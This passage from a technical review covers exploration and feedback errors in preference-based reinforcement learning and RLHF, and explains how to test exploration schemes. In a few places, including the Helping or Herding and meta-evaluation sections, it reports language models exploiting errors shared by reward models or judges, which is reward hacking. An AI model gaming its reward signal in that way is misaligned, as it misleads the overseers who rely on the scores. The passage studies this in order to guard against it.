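The bonus raised the average in 12 of the 14 comparisons and never lowered it. But any single comparison is weak evidence. The 80% average for Door Close with 500 labels has a standard deviation of 40 percentage points, which is what four perfect runs and one complete failure would produce. Liang and colleagues also tried several decay rates for the bonus and reported the best, an advantage the versions without a bonus did not have.

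They compared RUNE with three other bonuses that reward an agent for reaching unfamiliar or unpredictable states, whatever the reward models predict. All three helped PEBBLE learn faster, but RUNE helped most. Some of RUNE's benefit may therefore come from exploring more, and some from exploring where the reward is uncertain.

The researchers also found that on Door Open, the learned reward was closer to the true one with RUNE. Compared with the success rates, this is more direct evidence that exploration can correct a learned reward. But the teacher made no errors, so exploration only had to fill in missing information, not overcome noise or bias.

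### When noise keeps the bonus alive

Random errors in the labels make reward models disagree for longer. Suppose each of three models scores a behaviour by averaging its own sample of good/bad labels, coded as +1 and −1. If the teacher is wrong 5% of the time, each model needs 19 labels before the typical spread between their scores falls to 0.1. If the teacher is wrong 40% of the time, each needs 96. The bonus therefore keeps sending the agent back to the behaviour that the teacher judges least reliably.

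In this example the noise eventually averages out, but a neural network may memorise individual wrong labels instead. If each network memorises different ones, their predictions can keep differing even though there is nothing more to learn. The bonus then rewards the agent for visiting places where the labels happened to be wrong.

*RIME* (2024) provides the clearest test of RUNE with noisy labels. The researchers flipped a simulated teacher's preferences at random, using five error rates of up to 30%, and ran each method ten times on six tasks. The table shows averages over all five error rates, as scores for the first three tasks and success rates for the last three.

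| Task | PEBBLE | PEBBLE with RUNE's bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Walker | 692 | 584 |
| Cheetah | 605 | 424 |
| Quadruped | 209 | 153 |
| Button Press | 50% | 27% |
| Sweep Into | 19% | 15% |
| Hammer | 26% | 12% |

The averages were lower with the bonus on all six tasks, although results varied widely between runs. Two other methods designed to learn from fewer labels, SURF and MRN, also did worse than PEBBLE on every task. The researchers conclude that label quality matters more for methods that get more out of each label. They did not measure the networks' disagreement, so it is unclear whether RUNE fell behind because noise kept its bonus high or for the same reason as the other two methods.

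Real people may be noisier than these simulated teachers. The researchers also asked five students with no background in robotics to judge a simulated robot learning backflips. Nearly 40% of their labels contradicted a reward function written by experts.

People may also make more errors on the comparisons that an uncertain learner is most likely to query. Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, simulated teachers who make more mistakes when two clips look alike, or when the reward model predicts nearly equal rewards for them. The RIME algorithm, which filters out suspicious labels, performed badly under some of these patterns. In most settings, methods without a filter did better.

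A learner can avoid some of these errors by distinguishing cases where its models disagree from cases where the two clips are about equally good. If three models each predict a 50% chance that a person will prefer the first clip, they agree that the clips are about equally good, and another label would add little. If they predict 10%, 50% and 90%, the average is the same, but a label could show which model is right. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* warns that choosing questions only by how informative they seem can produce questions that people struggle to answer. Choosing questions by information gain tends to produce easier ones, because a question scores higher when the learner expects the person to be sure of the answer.

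### When the models share a mistake

Biased labels cause the opposite problem. Suppose a teacher always prefers flashy movements, and three models score a flashy failure 0.85, 0.90 and 0.95, although its true value is 0.2. Every model overestimates the value by at least 0.65, but the standard deviation is only 0.04, so the agent receives almost no bonus for investigating. If bias raises every prediction by the same amount, the mean rises but the standard deviation doesn't change. The agent therefore pursues the flashy failure for its high score, and the designer can't detect the error from the models' disagreement.

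*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) makes the same point about panels of judges in general. Disagreement gives information about the errors specific to each judge, but none about an error they all share.

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023) found such shared errors in language models. They combined the scores of several reward models to make it harder for a language model to exploit any one model's errors. This reduced the problem, and it worked better when the reward models were pretrained separately (pretraining is the first and longest stage of training) than when they differed only in the final stage. But even the separately pretrained models shared some error patterns, which the language model still exploited.

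Disagreement among RUNE's three networks is probably even less likely to reveal an error they share. The networks have the same design and learn from the same labels, so they differ only in their initial weights and the order of the training data. Adding a fourth network trained on those labels wouldn't help.

Later work found the same limit with AI judges. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), several language models rated another model's answers to school maths problems. Their combined rating rose more smoothly than a single model's rating, but late in training it kept rising while the share of correct answers fell, as also happened with a single judge. No people gave feedback, but the problems had known answers, so the researchers could measure accuracy independently of the ratings.

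### Choosing which responses people compare

A language model's action is a whole response, so exploring means choosing which responses people see. In the standard procedure, the model writes two responses to the same prompt and a person picks the better one. A poor response wastes a little of the person's time but does no damage, so exploration is safer than with a robot.

Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, tested whether a more careful choice of responses would save labels. For each prompt, Gemini Nano, a small language model from Google, wrote 100 candidates, and the program picked two for comparison. The researchers tried four ways of picking them:

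- Passive exploration takes two responses at random.
- Boltzmann exploration favours responses with a high predicted reward and ignores uncertainty.
- Infomax takes the pair for which an ensemble of ten small networks disagrees most about which response a person would prefer.
- Double Thompson sampling picks one of the ten networks at random and takes its favourite response, then picks again at random until it has a different favourite to compare with the first.

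The last two both use uncertainty, but they can ask very different questions. Suppose there are only three networks and three responses, with these predicted rewards:

| | Network 1 | Network 2 | Network 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Response B | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Response C | −0.9 | 0.0 | 0.5 |

Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the predicted chance that a person prefers B to C is 82%, 65% or 52%, depending on the network. The predicted chance that they prefer A to B is 40%, 47% or 55%. Infomax therefore selects B and C for comparison, because the spread of predictions is about twice as large for that pair. But every network rates C below B, so the person's answer is unlikely to change which response the program ranks first. Double Thompson sampling compares A with B, because at least one network rates each of them highest and none rates C highest.

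The results fit this explanation. Infomax did very well early on but later fell far behind double Thompson sampling, which did best overall. Passive exploration needed 30,000 labels to perform as well as double Thompson sampling did with about a tenth as many. Boltzmann exploration was the best of the methods that ignored uncertainty, but it also needed far more labels.

Tracking uncertainty can keep an agent from discarding a good response because of misleading early labels. For one prompt, the simulated rater preferred one response to another 57.5% of the time. Double Thompson sampling at times predicted the opposite preference, but its estimate was still uncertain, and with more feedback it came to predict the preference correctly. Boltzmann exploration had no measure of uncertainty and was still wrong after 40,000 labels.

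All the feedback in the experiment was simulated by a reward model built on the larger Gemini Pro and trained on real people's preferences. It made each choice at random with Bradley–Terry probabilities. When a comparison was repeated, the two choices matched only about 62% of the time, which corresponds to an error rate of roughly 26% if every comparison is equally hard. So double Thompson sampling reduced the number of labels needed even with heavy noise, whereas RUNE's bonus seemed to hurt performance. One possible reason for the difference is that the noise in this experiment followed the formula the learner assumed, with most errors on close comparisons. In the tests reported in *RIME*, obvious comparisons were as likely to be mislabeled as close ones.

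The simulator also scored the final responses. If it had a bias, a method that learned the bias faster would have looked better. The experiment therefore measures how quickly a program learns the simulator's preferences, not how well it satisfies people.

### Comparisons that leave the important question open

Double Thompson sampling and RUNE both lead the learner to try uncertain options. The principle of optimism is a more formal version of this idea, in which the learner acts as if each option were as good as the data plausibly allow. Preferences complicate optimism because a comparison reveals only the difference between two rewards, so the learner can be uncertain how a response compares with one alternative even when it has a good estimate of how that response compares with another.

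Li and Yan (2025) proved in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* that existing optimistic algorithms can explore very badly. In one of their examples, the best of three responses has a true reward of 1 and the other two have 0. The algorithm measures its uncertainty about each response against a fixed policy, which in the simplest case always gives the best response.

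At first, the algorithm may not have compared the best response with anything. Its data then don't rule out that the other two are much better, so optimism makes the algorithm favour them. It draws both responses for the next comparison from those two, so the person compares two bad responses and the algorithm learns nothing about how they compare with the best one.

Li and Yan proved that, with a probability of at least 16%, the algorithm performs poorly in every round after the first, up to round

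½ × e^(r_max/β)

where r_max is the highest possible reward and β is the strength of a penalty for departing from the original language model. With r_max = 1 and β = 0.1, this is about 11,000 rounds. With β = 0.05, it is about 240 million.

Drawing one of the two responses from the fixed policy instead, as some other algorithms do, can also fail if that policy is poor. Two grandmasters will both beat a beginner, so those games won't show which grandmaster is stronger. In Li and Yan's second example, the original language model nearly always gives a terrible response and rarely gives either of two good ones, so comparing new responses with its output provides little information about which good response is better. If each good response has a one in 10,000 chance and the best is worth 10, the algorithm can perform poorly for 10,000 rounds.

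Li and Yan constructed these worst cases to show what the algorithms' design permits. The guaranteed probability of failure in the second example is only one in 64, and the guaranteed loss is 0.01 per round.

Their own algorithm draws one response from the current policy and the other from the previous one. It measures uncertainty against a policy it updates every round, so the standard of comparison improves as the policy does. They proved that its total loss over T rounds grows no faster than about T^((β+1)/(β+2)), so the average loss per round approaches zero without the exponential delay. The proof covers a simplified setting with a fixed list of responses and no prompts. It also assumes that people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula, which allows for noise but not bias.

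### A tenfold saving and a projected thousandfold one

*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, March 2026) reported a larger experiment that also trained the language model. The 2024 experiment trained only a reward model, which chose among the language model's responses.

For each prompt, a nine-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma model wrote 16 responses. The program then applied the infomax rule, choosing the pair for which an ensemble of 100 small networks disagreed most about the likely preference. One prompt asked whether a comment about water-rich foods was positive or negative. The networks disagreed least about "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and a person's choice between those would have provided almost no information. They disagreed most about "positive" and "Neutral."

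Asghari and colleagues compared this with offline training, which collects all the labels on the original model's responses before any preference training. In their experiments, their method needed fewer than 20,000 labels to match offline training on 200,000.

The thousandfold saving is a projection. The researchers fitted a curve to each method's win rate, the average probability that the simulator preferred its responses to the original model's:

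win rate = 1 − 0.5 × (n/a)^(−b)

Here n is the number of labels, and a and b are fitted separately for each method. Extending the curves suggests that their method with a million labels would match offline training with a billion, which is 5,000 times the 200,000 labels in the offline result they measured.

The projection is sensitive to the fitted values of b. If the saving is tenfold at 20,000 labels and a thousandfold at a million, b must be about 2.2 times as large for the new method as for offline training. If b were only 1.8 times as large, the saving at a million labels would be about 230-fold. The formula also assumes that every method's win rate approaches 100% with enough labels. Dwaracherla and colleagues had observed that their own curves seemed to level off, and explained that a reward model of any fixed size eventually stops improving.

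Using uncertainty accounted for only part of the measured saving. Updating the reward model and language model after every batch of 64 labels, without using uncertainty, also did much better than offline training. Performance in such training tends to collapse after a while, but the researchers prevented this by adding a small positive number to every training signal.

The feedback was again simulated, this time by a reward model built on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback. The same model scored the results. The saving has not been measured with real raters, whose biases may differ from the model's.

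### Seeking uncertainty or avoiding it

Other researchers use pessimistic learners, which subtract the disagreement from the mean reward instead of adding it, so that the agent avoids behaviour the reward models can't predict. With a weight of 0.5 on the disagreement, the score for pulling the drawer handle falls to 0.5 − 0.122, or 0.378, and the arm pushes instead. *UMM-RM* (2025) lists ensembles and objectives that account for uncertainty among the main defences against reward hacking.

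Pessimists argue that a high but uncertain score is often a mistake, and that an agent searching for the highest score tends to find such mistakes, which is how reward over-optimisation begins. Optimists reply that an agent that avoids everything uncertain never collects the labels that would show which high scores are real.

Which side is right depends largely on whether new labels will arrive. Suppose pulling the handle is equally likely to be worth 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8, and pushing is worth 0.6. Pulling on the first attempt earns 0.1 less on average than pushing would. But if one accurate label then reveals the true value of pulling, the arm can pull if that value is 0.8 and push otherwise, for an average of 0.667 per later attempt. Trying the handle therefore gives a higher expected total reward if the arm will make at least three attempts, including the first.

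If the learned reward is frozen, each pull the agent makes because of the bonus loses 0.1 on average, and the agent never learns this because it receives no new labels.

Errors in the labels weaken the case for optimism. With noisy labels, the arm has to pull more times to learn whether pulling is better, and a biased teacher may lead it to estimate that pulling is worth 0.8 when it is worth 0.2.

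A designer can use both approaches in the same system, choosing responses with uncertain rewards for people to compare and cautious responses for users. Asghari and colleagues partly separate the two by using uncertainty to choose which pairs to ask about, but training the language model on a single best estimate of the reward, with no bonus or penalty for uncertainty. RUNE can't separate them because its bonus is part of the reward that the agent learns to maximise, so the bonus has to fade before the agent's final behaviour is set.

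Pessimism doesn't protect against a shared bias either. If all the models give a flashy failure nearly the same high score, subtracting their disagreement barely lowers it.

### Annotators who prefer typical text

Reward models are likely to share a bias that makes a language model explore less. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verbalized Sampling* that annotators tend to prefer familiar, predictable text, even when a more unusual response is just as good. They call this typicality bias.

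They tested it on HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated responses for both correctness and overall helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings and measured how typical each response was by the probability that an untuned language model gave to its words. The more typical responses tended to get higher helpfulness ratings. The researchers modelled the reward as

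reward = true quality + α × log(probability under the original model) + noise

and estimated α at 0.57 using one language model's probabilities and 0.65 using another's. Both estimates were clearly above zero.

Unlike the label-saving experiments, this test used real people's judgements, but it treated correctness as the only component of true quality. Typical text may also be clearer or better organised, which would justify some of the preference for it.

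Training amplifies the bias. With a penalty of strength β for departing from the original model, the trained model gives each response a probability proportional to

(original probability)^(1 + α/β) × e^(true quality/β)

Suppose two jokes are equally funny, but the original model tells the familiar one twice as often. If α = 0.2 and β = 0.1, the exponent is 3, so the trained model tells the familiar joke eight times as often. The chance that two random samples are different jokes falls from 44% to 20%. People therefore compare the two less often and have fewer chances to choose the unusual one.

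This narrowing of a model's output is called mode collapse, and it limits every method that selects from the model's own responses. If all 16 candidates are the same joke, the program cannot choose an informative pair. *PRISM* (2026) describes the same problem in later training, where repeated samples follow the same path and rarer but better outputs become harder to find.

Mode collapse is common but not inevitable. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that some models, on some datasets, produce more varied text than the data they should match.

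Zhang and colleagues propose a remedy that needs no retraining. The user asks, for example, for five jokes about coffee with their probabilities instead of one joke. In creative writing, this raised diversity by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1 compared with asking for a single response. The probabilities may not be the reason, though, because *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that this prompt did about as well as, or worse than, simply asking for many answers.

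Either kind of prompt could give annotators a wider choice of responses to compare, which would force exploration with little extra effort. Zhang and colleagues mention exploration in reinforcement learning only as a possible use. If the annotators still prefer typical text, they will favour the familiar joke again in their new labels, however many alternatives they see.

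## Testing whether forced exploration helped

Most of the experiments described so far changed one thing at a time, so they can show that a scheme helped but rarely why it helped. A designer can separate the possible reasons by testing every combination of two kinds of feedback error (noise and bias), two reward settings (frozen and live), and three exploration settings (none, random exploration at a matched rate, and the scheme under test), which gives 12 groups of training runs.

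### Running the test

1. Choose a task in which a program can check success without using the learned reward, and in which agents sometimes get stuck. If they never do, the scheme has nothing to fix.
2. Write two simulated teachers that are wrong equally often, say on 20% of comparisons. The noisy teacher flips each answer independently. The biased teacher follows a consistent wrong rule, such as giving extra credit for fast movement.
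3. Give every group the same number of labels. For the frozen groups, collect all the labels before training and use the same fitted reward in all three exploration settings. For the live groups, spread the labels over training.
4. Run the scheme and log how often it explores in each stretch of training. Then run the random group with the same number of exploratory moves, at randomly chosen times.
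5. Switch exploration off and test every trained agent on the same set of new tasks.

| Question | Comparison |
|---|---|
| Does exploring help at all? | Random exploration against none |
| Does the scheme explore better than chance? | The scheme against random exploration |
| Does it help by correcting the learned reward? | The scheme's gain over no exploration with a live reward, against the same gain with a frozen one |
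| Does it still help when errors are systematic? | The scheme's gain with the biased teacher, against its gain with the noisy one |

Random exploration at a matched rate is the easiest control for designers to leave out, because it is natural to compare only runs with and without the scheme, and because the rate to match isn't known until the scheme has run. Without this control, designers would credit the scheme with gains that any kind of exploration would have produced. In the tests of LoopRoute, for example, taking the next-best action accounted for a large part of the gain.

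If the scheme keeps to one direction for three moves at a time, the random group should too, so that the groups differ only in when and where they explore. A bonus like RUNE's has no separate exploratory moves to count, so the designer can keep a second set of value estimates without the bonus and count the steps on which the highest-valued action differs between the two sets.

### Choosing the errors

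Two teachers with the same error rate can harm training by very different amounts. Li and colleagues trained an agent to balance a pole using preferences from a small AI model that compared images, and 45.8% of those preferences were wrong. The agent still scored about −201, compared with −2,237 when the error rate was the same but the errors were random (scores closer to zero are better). The model's errors did little harm because most of them were on images that looked alike.

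Structured errors can also be worse than random ones. In another test, a simulated teacher made all its mistakes on the pairs whose scores under the learned reward were closest. At a 30% error rate, a simulated cheetah scored an average of 182, compared with 473 under random errors. A simulated walker did better with the structured errors, averaging 498 compared with 363. All these agents used RIME's label filter and the averages cover only five runs, but the difference between the two tasks is a good reason to test more than one.

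Whether an exploration scheme seems to help can also depend on the kind of error in the feedback. In *RIME*'s tests, RUNE's bonus lowered average scores when errors were random. Li and colleagues tested four methods on the cheetah task under eight patterns of error, most of them tied to features of the clips, and found RUNE the most stable.

A biased teacher is a useful test only if its bias changes which behaviour scores highest. Otherwise the exploration scheme will seem to cope with a bias that would have done no harm anyway. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports that systematic calibration errors hardly affected the accuracy of reward models for language models. Random errors lowered accuracy, which on one benchmark was 0.804 with a quarter of the labels corrupted, 0.757 with half and 0.532 with all of them.

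### What to hold equal and what to report

Every group needs the same number of labels, the same number of environment steps (including those spent exploring) and the same tuning effort.

The same number of labels can take different amounts of work. Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026), in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, point out that a preference requires the teacher to assess two clips, while a rating requires only one. *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a study that fixed the teacher's time rather than the number of labels. Ten experts used each of two labelling tools for seven three-minute rounds, but ten people were too few to show a significant difference in mistakes.

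Trying ten settings of the exploration scheme but only one of the control favours the scheme. Kharyal and colleagues set a good example by trying their own feedback schedule on the rival methods and, when it made those methods worse, letting them keep their usual schedules.

The designer should report five results separately:

- Task performance, both during training and with exploration switched off.
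- The learned reward, scored with a single saved copy of the model.
- The share of runs that loop, using a different definition of a loop from the one that triggers the scheme.
- The number of distinct states visited.
- The teacher's effort, in labels, minutes and perceived workload. Kharyal and colleagues measured workload with the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire scored from 1 to 7, and their participants averaged 2.05.

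Looping can fall a long way with no gain in task performance. Suppose 100 runs without a repetition trigger and 100 runs with one end like this:

| | Succeed | Loop | Fail in another way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the trigger | 25 | 50 | 25 |
| With the trigger | 25 | 10 | 65 |

The trigger reduces looping by 40 percentage points, but the agents that leave their loops wander until time runs out. They also visit more states, so two of the five results improve even though the agents get no better at the task. DeLoop's main result looked similar, as looping fell sharply but the success rate rose by only 0.8 percentage points.

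The totals can also stay the same when the trigger changes which runs succeed. It might help five runs succeed that would otherwise have looped, and cause five others to fail by interrupting useful repetition. To detect this, the designer can run each task twice from the same random seed, once with the trigger and once without, and compare the outcomes of each pair.

### How many runs the test needs

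Suppose each group attempts 300 tasks and succeeds on about 25% of them. The standard error of the difference between two groups is

√(2 × 0.25 × 0.75 / 300) ≈ 0.035

or 3.5 percentage points. By convention, a difference is significant if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. For an 80% chance of a significant result (80% power), the true gain has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger:

(1.96 + 0.84) × 3.5 ≈ 10 points

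The scheme would therefore have to raise the success rate from 25% to about 35%. Detecting a true gain of five points would take about 1,250 tasks per group, and detecting a gain of 0.8 points, the size of DeLoop's, would take more than 45,000.

Some questions need even more data, such as whether the scheme helps more with a live reward than with a frozen one. Answering this requires comparing two differences, the gain with each reward. With 300 tasks per group, the standard error of that comparison rises to 5 points, so the gains have to differ by about 14 points for the test to detect the difference reliably.

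Using the same tasks in every group can reduce these numbers. If the scheme changes the outcome of only 10% of tasks, a test that compares the groups task by task has a standard error of about 1.8 points and can detect a gain of about 5 points.

However, testing one trained agent on 300 tasks measures that agent's success rate, which can differ from the scheme's average over many training runs. Suppose the success rates of agents trained in the same way have a standard deviation of 8 points. With ten training runs per group, this variation alone gives the difference between two group averages a standard error of 3.6 points, however many tasks each agent attempts.

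With 12 groups, there is also a good chance that some difference will look significant by luck. Kharyal and colleagues made four comparisons in each environment, so they divided the significance threshold of 0.05 by four. A designer who compares the scheme with both controls in all four combinations of error and reward makes eight comparisons. Dividing the threshold by eight raises the smallest detectable gain from about 10 points to nearly 13, so it is better to choose one main comparison beforehand.

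### Simulated teachers and B-Pref

Running this many tests is rarely practical without simulated teachers. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) introduced a set that researchers still use. Each teacher is a program that compares two clips using the task's true reward, which the agent never sees. The oracle teacher makes no errors, and each of the other five departs from it in one way, so researchers can measure the effect of each flaw separately.

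Lee and colleagues tested two algorithms, PEBBLE and PrefPPO, and presented the results as charts. Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues reran PEBBLE with B-Pref's code and published the numbers below in *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards* (2024). Each number is the agent's performance divided by that of an agent trained on the true reward, averaged over training. The agents received 1,000 labels for Walker, 2,000 for Quadruped and 20,000 for Button Press.

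| Teacher | How it answers | Kind of error | Walker | Quadruped | Button Press |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | Prefers the clip with the higher true reward | None | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.72 |
| Stoc | Chooses at random with Bradley–Terry probabilities | Noise | 0.81 | 0.56 | 0.72 |
| Mistake | Gives the wrong answer 10% of the time | Noise | 0.76 | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| Myopic | Gives more weight to the end of each clip | Bias | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.68 |
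| Equal | Calls two clips with similar rewards equally good | Slight bias | 0.88 | 1.1 | 0.77 |
| Skip | Refuses to compare two poor clips | Missing labels | 0.85 | 1.0 | 0.75 |

The Mistake teacher reduced PEBBLE's performance the most, by about 11% on Walker, 41% on Quadruped and 21% on Button Press. The Stoc teacher reduced it by about 40% on Quadruped but had little or no effect elsewhere. The Myopic teacher reduced it by between 1% and 7%. Equal and Skip did no harm, and Lee and colleagues found that these two teachers could be more useful than the oracle on Quadruped. Standard deviations between runs were 0.13 to 0.26, so the small differences mean little.

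More labels did not remove the effect of the noise. On Quadruped, going from 500 labels to 2,000 raised PEBBLE's score from 0.56 to 0.94 with the oracle, but only from 0.48 to 0.55 with the Mistake teacher. PEBBLE probably used most of its extra labels on new pairs of clips, so the errors had little chance to average out.

B-Pref is a weak test of bias. Its Myopic teacher gives the first step of a 50-step clip less than 1% of the weight of the last, but a robot that is walking well at the end of a clip was probably walking well at the start. The bias is therefore likely to change few of the teacher's preferences. The groups trained on biased feedback need a teacher whose rule favours the wrong behaviour.

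B-Pref also has drawbacks for testing exploration. Lee and colleagues chose tasks with frequent rewards, partly to avoid the exploration problems that sparse rewards cause, so forced exploration has less to add. PEBBLE already begins with a period of exploration, which the experiment's designer must either remove or give to every group.

The third drawback is that the summary score, the interquartile mean, averages only the middle half of the runs. If two agents out of ten get stuck and a scheme frees both, the score may not change, because it leaves out the worst runs. The designer should also report the share of runs that failed.

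These teachers compare pairs of clips, but *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) adapts the five flawed ones to label single clips as good or bad by checking whether each clip's score passes a threshold.

### Checking the result with real teachers

Kharyal and colleagues cite a review of research from 2012 to 2024, which found that fewer than half of the proposed preference-learning algorithms had been tested with people other than their inventors. Recent comparisons suggest that simulated teachers are only sometimes a good substitute for people.

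*Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares feedback from a simulated teacher with feedback from people on seven datasets. Agents averaged 78.6 with the simulated teacher and 75.5 with people, but on one walking dataset the score fell from 108.1 with the simulated teacher to 90.8 with people. Kharyal and colleagues also found only a small gap when eight people rated clips of simulated robots. But those people used between four and 12 rating levels and, unlike the simulated teacher, often gave different ratings to clips with similar true rewards.

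The gap can be much wider. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) reports that people's preferences contradicted the true reward 60% and 55% of the time on two datasets of a simulated robot hand. Random answers would contradict it about 50% of the time, so the 60% figure suggests that people were judging by a different standard. In some comparisons in *Residual Reward Models* (2025), for example, most labellers preferred the clip with the lower true reward because the robot in the other clip looked clumsy, even though the screen displayed both rewards.

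A language model can also stand in for people. *RLHS* (2025) describes a check in which 30 people judged each of ten shopping scenarios, and the model agreed with the majority every time. That result is consistent with a true agreement rate as low as 69%. Comparing the model with a majority vote also hides how much individuals differ, so the check can't show whether the model's answers are as noisy as a person's.

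In the comparisons on robot datasets, people judged recordings collected in advance, so they never saw an agent change in response to their feedback. Metz and colleagues note that feedback depends on the person's knowledge and tiredness and on the state of the agent, all of which forced exploration affects. An agent that explores behaves worse for a while, and its teacher may lower their standards, lose patience or stop responding. A simulated teacher with a fixed error rate responds the same way to all three exploration groups, so it can't show these effects.

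In some simulations, the teacher's standards change during training. In B-Pref, the thresholds for Skip and Equal rise as the agent improves. Kharyal and colleagues simulated a teacher who draws fine distinctions between poor attempts early in training and later groups them all as low quality. But neither simulated teacher reacts to exploration itself.

The designer therefore needs to repeat at least part of the test with people, using a live reward and all three exploration settings, and randomly assigning each person to one setting. Yu and colleagues found that people's standards can drift even when the behaviour does not change, so the designer should compare the groups with each other at the same stage of training, not with their own earlier feedback. Mixing in a few clips of known quality throughout the session would show whether the teachers become less accurate when the agent explores.

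The number of teachers now limits how small a gain the test can detect. With 25 teachers per group, the test has about an 80% chance of detecting a gain of 0.8 standard deviations in task performance. With ten per group, the gain has to be about 1.25 standard deviations for the same chance of detection.
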